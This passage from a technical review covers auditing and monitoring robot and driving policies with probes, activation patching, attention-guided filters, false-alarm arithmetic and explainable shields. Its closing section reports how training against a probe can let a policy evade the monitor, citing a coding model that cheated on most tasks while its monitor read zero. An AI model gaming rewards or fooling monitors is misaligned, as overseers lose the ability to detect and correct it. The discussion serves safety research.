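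If all ten workers go along the top, the gain is about 1.55 for the centre and then 0.69 for the bottom. A threshold of 0.05 would forbid both, 1 would forbid only the centre, and 2 would forbid neither. Shah and colleagues cite 0.01 to 2 as the effective range, so in this example which constraints the method finds depends on the threshold.

In the main illustration, one expert preferred grass and the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. The method identified the water squares from 20 unlabelled records on a six-by-six grid. It also marked several harmless squares that neither expert had visited.

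On a five-by-five grid, the method's error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. But modelling different preferences can't explain much of this advantage. In a separate comparison over 50 sets of records, the error was 0.027 for a version that assumed a single type of expert and 0.023 for the version with two types. The share of marked squares that were really forbidden rose only from 86 to 87 per cent, a difference much smaller than the variation between sets.

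The method also requires the number of expert types as an input, and it can infer only absolute bans. If one worker crosses the centre square once, the method treats that square as permitted, even if everyone else goes round it. So if a rule allowed each worker one crossing per week, the method would infer no restriction on the centre as soon as anyone used that allowance.

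## How could these signals be used to audit a policy?

A developer who has penalised a driving policy for tailgating will want to know before release whether the penalty worked. The car's operator may want a warning when the policy is about to fail, and after a crash an investigator will want to know why it failed. Attention weights, probes and sparse features could help with all three tasks, but each task needs different evidence.

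To show that the penalty changed the driving as intended, the developer has to compare policies trained with and without it, preferably over several training runs each. Benabdelouahad and colleagues suggest inspecting attention, since it differs between rewards, but a policy can attend more to the car ahead and still follow it too closely.

A signal used only as a warning can meet a much lower standard. It can be a by-product of whatever causes the failure, as long as it appears early enough, rarely gives false alarms and still works on new roads. *Progress Probes $P^2$* reports that small probes on π0.5 detected failed tasks at least about as well as monitors built on separate vision-language models.

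Explaining an incident is the hardest job because it concerns a single event. To reproduce the failure in a replay, the investigator needs the exact inputs, the network's weights and any random numbers the planner used. They can then change one suspected cause at a time. For example, if a car still fails to brake after they remove the glare from the camera image, the glare did not cause the failure.

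### A worked audit

Suppose a developer claims that a driving policy "respects a following distance". A testable version, with invented numbers, is that on a straight motorway at 20 m/s, the policy slows down whenever the car ahead is less than 40 metres away, and that it does so because its network registers the short gap. An audit may support the claim about behaviour but not the claim about the network, or the reverse.

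The policy could also slow down because it is closing in on the car ahead. A policy that responds only to time-to-collision would pass many tests, since short gaps often come with a closing speed. But when both cars travel at 20 m/s, no collision is due, however short the gap. The auditor therefore builds pairs of scenes in which both cars travel at the same speed, with the lead car 50 metres ahead in one scene and 30 metres ahead in the other. The edit has to cover past frames too, as in the paired hazard scenes of *ReactBench-AD*, or the lead car will seem to have suddenly jumped 20 metres closer. In a control pair, the lead car stays 50 metres ahead in both scenes, while a car in the next lane is 50 metres ahead in one and 30 in the other.

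The auditor then measures the action. Suppose the policy holds its speed at 50 metres, brakes at 0.8 m/s² at 30 metres, and doesn't react to the car in the next lane. These results are promising, but the auditor should also let the drives continue, because a policy that brakes briefly and then closes up again does not keep the distance. A car that settles 1 m/s below the lead car's speed needs about ten seconds to regain the missing 10 metres. If a program outside the network enforces a minimum gap, the auditor has to record the network's action before that program changes it.

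Testing many gaps between 20 and 60 metres shows whether the braking pattern changes near 40. If braking increases steadily as the gap shrinks, the policy may just have learned to keep more space, and the network may not contain a 40-metre limit.

So far, the auditor has needed only the policy's inputs and outputs. Looking inside the policy is worthwhile because no test covers every road, and knowing what the braking depends on helps predict where it will fail. If the braking depends on the width of the vehicle ahead, for instance, the policy may follow motorcycles too closely.

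To find candidate signals, the auditor records activations and trains a probe on them to predict whether the gap to the lead car is below 40 metres. The probe's accuracy is compared with the usual baselines, which are probes trained on raw inputs and on shuffled labels. If the policy has a token for each vehicle, the lead car's token is the obvious place to start, and the attention weights on it can help the auditor choose which heads to test.

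The intervention copies the lead car's activation from the 50-metre run into the 30-metre run. If $a$ is the policy's acceleration, the share of the braking that this removes is

$$R = \frac{a_{\text{patched}} - a_{30}}{a_{50} - a_{30}}$$

With $a_{50} = 0$, $a_{30} = -0.8$ and $a_{\text{patched}} = -0.2$, $R$ is 0.75. Patching the car in the next lane, or making a random change of the same size, should give a much lower $R$. Such edits are practical in control policies. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) applies them to a frozen navigation policy for several quadrotor drones, in tasks that include following a set speed profile.

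Even a large $R$ doesn't show what the patch changed. The lead car's activation contains its position, so the patch may have replaced a distance of 30 metres with one of 50 without changing any signal that the gap is too short. Two smaller edits can help distinguish a signal for distance from a signal for the limit. Moving the lead car from 42 to 38 metres crosses the limit, while moving it from 30 to 26 does not. A signal for the limit should change much more in the first case, whereas a signal for distance should change by similar amounts in both.

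Finally, the auditor keeps the probe, the layer and the patch unchanged and repeats the tests on scenes set aside at the start, including scenes with motorcycles, rain or bends. If the policy slows down in all 200 unseen short-gap scenes, its true failure rate on such scenes could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent (the 95 per cent upper confidence limit).

| Step | Access needed | What would count against the claim |
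|---|---|---|
| State the claim | None | Nobody can say which gap and which response it means |
| Build paired scenes | Simulator or editable recordings | The edit changes something besides the gap |
| Measure the action | Inputs and outputs | The car doesn't slow, or slows as much for the next lane |
| Locate signals | Activations | The probe does no better than its controls |
| Intervene | Activations, including the ability to change them | The patch removes no more braking than a random change |
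| Test unseen scenes | Outputs for behaviour, activations for signals | Either result disappears |

The auditor should write down the last column, with numerical thresholds, before running any tests. If only the internal tests fail, the car may still keep its distance, but the developer can no longer claim to know why it does.

### A filter guided by one attention head

A robot arm has to touch the object it is fetching and avoid everything else, so a collision filter needs to know which object is the target. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified the target using a single attention head of π0.5, which learned mainly by imitation.

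Park and colleagues chose the head from four profiling episodes, one for each task in a single group. A filter with exact object positions prevented collisions during these runs, so that crashes wouldn't distort the measurements. For every head, they averaged the attention on the relevant object, which was the target while the arm was reaching and the destination while it was placing. Head 3 in layer 12 scored highest, and they used it in all their main experiments, including those on three groups of tasks that the profiling had not covered.

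When the policy runs, the system adds up this head's attention on each object over a short window of recent steps and divides it by the object's area in the image:

$$d_i = \frac{\sum_t m_{i,t}}{\sum_t \alpha_{i,t}}$$

An object's attention density is $m_{i,t}/\alpha_{i,t}$, where $m_{i,t}$ is the attention on object $i$ at step $t$ and $\alpha_{i,t}$ is its visible area. Suppose a bowl gets 0.2 of the attention and covers 400 pixels, while a stove gets 0.4 and covers 2,000. The bowl has a density of 0.0005 and the stove 0.0002, so the system treats the bowl as the target, although the stove gets more attention in total. If the two highest densities are too close, the system treats every object as an obstacle.

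The rest happens outside the policy. A separate vision model tracks the objects, and the filter approximates each one, and the robot's hand, as an ellipsoid. For each obstacle it computes a safety margin $h$, which is positive while the hand and the obstacle are apart, and requires

$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.2$, a margin of 10 centimetres may shrink to no less than 8 centimetres in the next step. The filter searches for the movement closest to the policy's own that satisfies an approximate version of this condition for every obstacle. If there is none, the robot stops.

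The benchmark has one obstacle, which sits near the target, sits in the arm's path, or moves during the episode. Park and colleagues compared their filter with the unfiltered policy and with a filter that gets the obstacle's exact position at the start but never updates it. The figures below are averages over the four groups of tasks. A safe success is an episode in which the robot finishes the task without a collision.

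| Obstacle | Measure | No filter | Fixed position | Attention-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the target | Collisions | 87.6% | 17.8% | 23.6% |
| Near the target | Safe successes | 11.5% | 63.1% | 59.9% |
| In the path | Collisions | 77.0% | 23.9% | 31.3% |
| In the path | Safe successes | 20.0% | 55.6% | 53.8% |
| Moving | Collisions | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% |
| Moving | Safe successes | 21.4% | 25.5% | 55.8% |

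The large gain with moving obstacles may come more from the tracker than from the attention head. The fixed-position filter uses a position that the obstacle has left, so any system that updates positions should do better. Comparing the attention-guided filter with one that uses the same tracker but has its target specified in advance would show how much the head contributes. With stationary obstacles, the attention-guided filter had only slightly more collisions than the filter with exact positions, even though no one had specified which object was the obstacle.

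Collisions still occur, partly because the filter protects only the hand, so the elbow can still hit things, and partly because tracking errors cause errors in the safety margin. Park and colleagues describe the margin as a practical measure rather than a formal guarantee.

The head is useful to the filter because its attention usually falls on the object the arm is approaching. This could happen even if the policy chose the object elsewhere in the network and the head had no effect on the movement. Park and colleagues never altered the head, so we don't know whether it affects the movement. The head also doesn't identify hazards. The filter uses it to find the target and treats the remaining objects as obstacles. Without the filter, the policy hit something in about 80 per cent of episodes. If the policy mistook a knife for its target, the head would probably follow the knife, and the filter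 would stop treating it as an obstacle.

Before the robot picked up its first object, the head's attention density on the target also predicted whether the episode would succeed, with a ROC-AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.55 for density on the destination. This makes the head a candidate for a warning system, because a warning signal only has to correlate with failure.

### How many alarms would be real?

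Whether a warning system is usable depends heavily on how rare the danger is. Suppose one step in 1,000 is hazardous, and a monitor detects 90 per cent of hazardous steps and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of safe ones. In 100,000 steps, it detects 90 of the 100 hazards and raises 4,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.8\%$$

At ten steps per second, this comes to about 1,800 false alarms an hour. An operator would soon ignore them, and a car that braked for each one would itself be a hazard.

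Pooling over time can help. If the monitor alerts only after three alarms in a row, and errors at successive steps are independent, the false-alarm rate drops from 5 per cent to 0.05³, or 0.0125 per cent, while detection drops from 90 per cent to 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. If one three-step window in 1,000 is hazardous, about 85 per cent of alerts are real. But successive steps are rarely independent. If each false alarm has a 90 per cent chance of continuing into the next step, three in a row occur in 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 4 per cent, of safe windows. The false-alarm rate and detection have then fallen by the same proportion, so still only 1.8 per cent of alerts are real.

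In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) pooled over much longer periods. Their monitor compares how a robot policy's attention changes over time with how it changed in a successful run, allowing for differences in speed, and stops the robot only if the deviation stays above a threshold for three seconds. They set the threshold using only successful episodes. For each one, they found the largest deviation that lasted three seconds, then set the threshold so that about 95 per cent of these values were at or below it. With 99 successful episodes, the threshold would be the 95th smallest value.

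On four vision-language-action models, the monitor stopped 87 to 100 per cent of failing episodes and 3 to 5 per cent of successful ones. The median stop came after 5 to 12 seconds of a 20-second episode. These rates are per episode, which is far better than the same rates per step. The policies failed in 8 to 52 per cent of these episodes, which used reworded instructions for familiar tasks. The share of stops that are justified depends on this failure rate. If the monitor stops 90 per cent of failures and 5 per cent of successes, about 82 per cent of its stops are justified when one episode in five fails, but only 1.8 per cent are when one in 1,000 fails.

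Waiting also takes time that a car may not have. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 60 metres in three seconds, and the driving-model probes of Liang and colleagues gave less than two seconds of warning. Pooling does not guarantee a strong signal either. In *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*, Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used three of the 1,024 attention heads in a robot navigation model trained on demonstrations. Their alarm sounds only when attention stays unusually spread out for several steps in a row. It detected 44.6 per cent of deviations, with a false-positive rate of 11.7 per cent.

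### Explaining safety without attention

Another approach is to put the constraint in a separate component that people can inspect. A shield is a filter that blocks an agent's unsafe actions, usually using a large table of the actions permitted in each state. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) turns this table into small decision trees.

The method needs a world model, which lists the possible states and the probability of each next state after every action. The method uses this model to calculate an action's risk, which is the probability of breaking the safety rule within a chosen number of steps if the agent takes that action and then always takes the safest one available. A state is safe if every action is within the risk limit, critical if only some are, and dangerous if none are but the agent has not yet broken the rule. Once the agent has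 broken the rule, the state is unsafe.

One tree shows which category a state belongs to, and another shows which actions the shield permits in that state. A third shows what could follow a blocked action, which would be useful after an incident. In an example by Rieder and colleagues, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. If the car keeps its speed, it reaches position 5, where even braking can't prevent a collision.

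In one highway task, the shield enforced a distance of 20 metres and allowed no risk. With three lanes and variable speed, its table had 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes, while the top-level tree had 57 and the trees for permitted actions averaged 45. These trees reproduce the shield exactly, so their faithfulness to it doesn't need to be tested. But they explain only the shield, not why the policy would have driven too close. The guarantee also depends on the world model, so it doesn't cover icy roads if the model assumes dry ones.

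Model checking can instead verify the policy itself. A program follows the policy through every state it can reach in a world model and calculates the exact probability of an outcome. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) uses these states to study the network. It builds a graph with a node for each neuron and weights each link by how strongly the two neurons' activations correlate over those states. It then scores each neuron, with high scores going to neurons that have strong links to other high-scoring neurons.

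Gross and Spieker's taxi agent, trained by reinforcement learning, has to carry passengers without running out of fuel. The inputs that scored highest for completing two jobs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs done. Cutting the connections from these inputs lowered the probability of completing both jobs from 1 to 0.25. Gross and Spieker take this as confirmation, but they don't report whether cutting other inputs might do as much damage. The single-job analysis used only 12 states, and the two-job analysis used 206. The method also requires a policy that considers only the current state, so it can't be used on a Decision Transformer with a history.

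An auditor can estimate risk from experience without a world model or access to the network. Davoodi and Komeili (2021), in *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models*, built a graph from about 600,000 logged steps of a simulated walking robot and used it to find which changes, such as a faster leg joint, would bring the robot closer to a fall. The explanation would be the same for any agent in that state, so it describes the situation rather than the policy.

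*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) trained two extra critics for a finished policy, one to estimate future reward and one to estimate future cost. It then summarised the agent's behaviour as a graph of typical situations and actions, with both estimates attached. The graph predicted the right action 63 per cent of the time for an ordinary agent, but 32 to 34 per cent of the time for agents with added safety training or a backup policy.

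Shefin and colleagues also tested their explanations on 270 people, who had to say what an agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed. For agents with safety measures, people who saw the full graph answered 77.4 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 73.7 per cent for people whose graph lacked the reward and risk estimates. For agents without safety measures, both groups scored 60.4 per cent. The reward and risk estimates helped only a little. People may also find an explanation easy to follow even when it doesn't help them predict the agent's actions well.

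| Approach | Guarantee | World model | Scale of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained shield | Limits risk, if the model is right | Needed | 232,216 table entries |
| Model checking with a co-activation graph | Exact probabilities for the policy, if the model is right | Needed | 206 states analysed |
| xSRL | None | Not needed | Two small navigation tasks |
| Attention, probes and patching | None | Not needed | Models with billions of parameters |

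For a rule as simple as a following distance, a shield is probably the better safeguard, because its limit is explicit and checkable. Internal signals are more useful where nobody can write a good world model, as with a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. However, *ActProbe* (2026) reports that failure detectors built on internal features transfer poorly between tasks. It monitors only the policy's actions, which also works when the developer keeps the network secret.

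### Training against the monitor

Using an internal monitor in training can make it unreliable. If developers penalise the driving policy whenever the probe from the worked audit detects a short gap, the policy can avoid the penalty by keeping its distance or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects short gaps. The probe's output would look the same in both cases. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, studied a language model that writes code and found a median monitor score of zero both in training runs that cheated on 9 to 16 per cent of tasks and in runs that cheated on about 90 per cent.

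There seems to be no published test of this in control policies. The nearest experiments train attention directly, as a teaching aid rather than a monitor. Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, recorded where people looked while they operated a robot, then trained a policy to imitate their actions with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, S)$$

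The second term measures how far the policy's attention $S$ differs from the human gaze $G$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Average success on 18 real tasks rose from 48.1 to 58.6 per cent, so the training changed behaviour as well as attention. But the loss applies to only one layer, and the experiment doesn't show whether attention there predicted the policy's actions better or worse after training.

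*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) adds a similar loss, but when improving attention would make the imitation of actions worse, the method removes the part of the attention update that conflicts with the action update. To a first approximation, the remaining update changes attention without changing the action loss. This protects performance, but it also means that an attention map could improve while the driving stays the same.

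To test the worry, a researcher could train several driving policies with the probe penalty and several without, then run all of them on the paired following-distance scenes. They should also train a new probe on each finished policy. If the original probe no longer detects short gaps but the new one does, and the cars still follow too closely, the penalty has changed the signal but not the behaviour.
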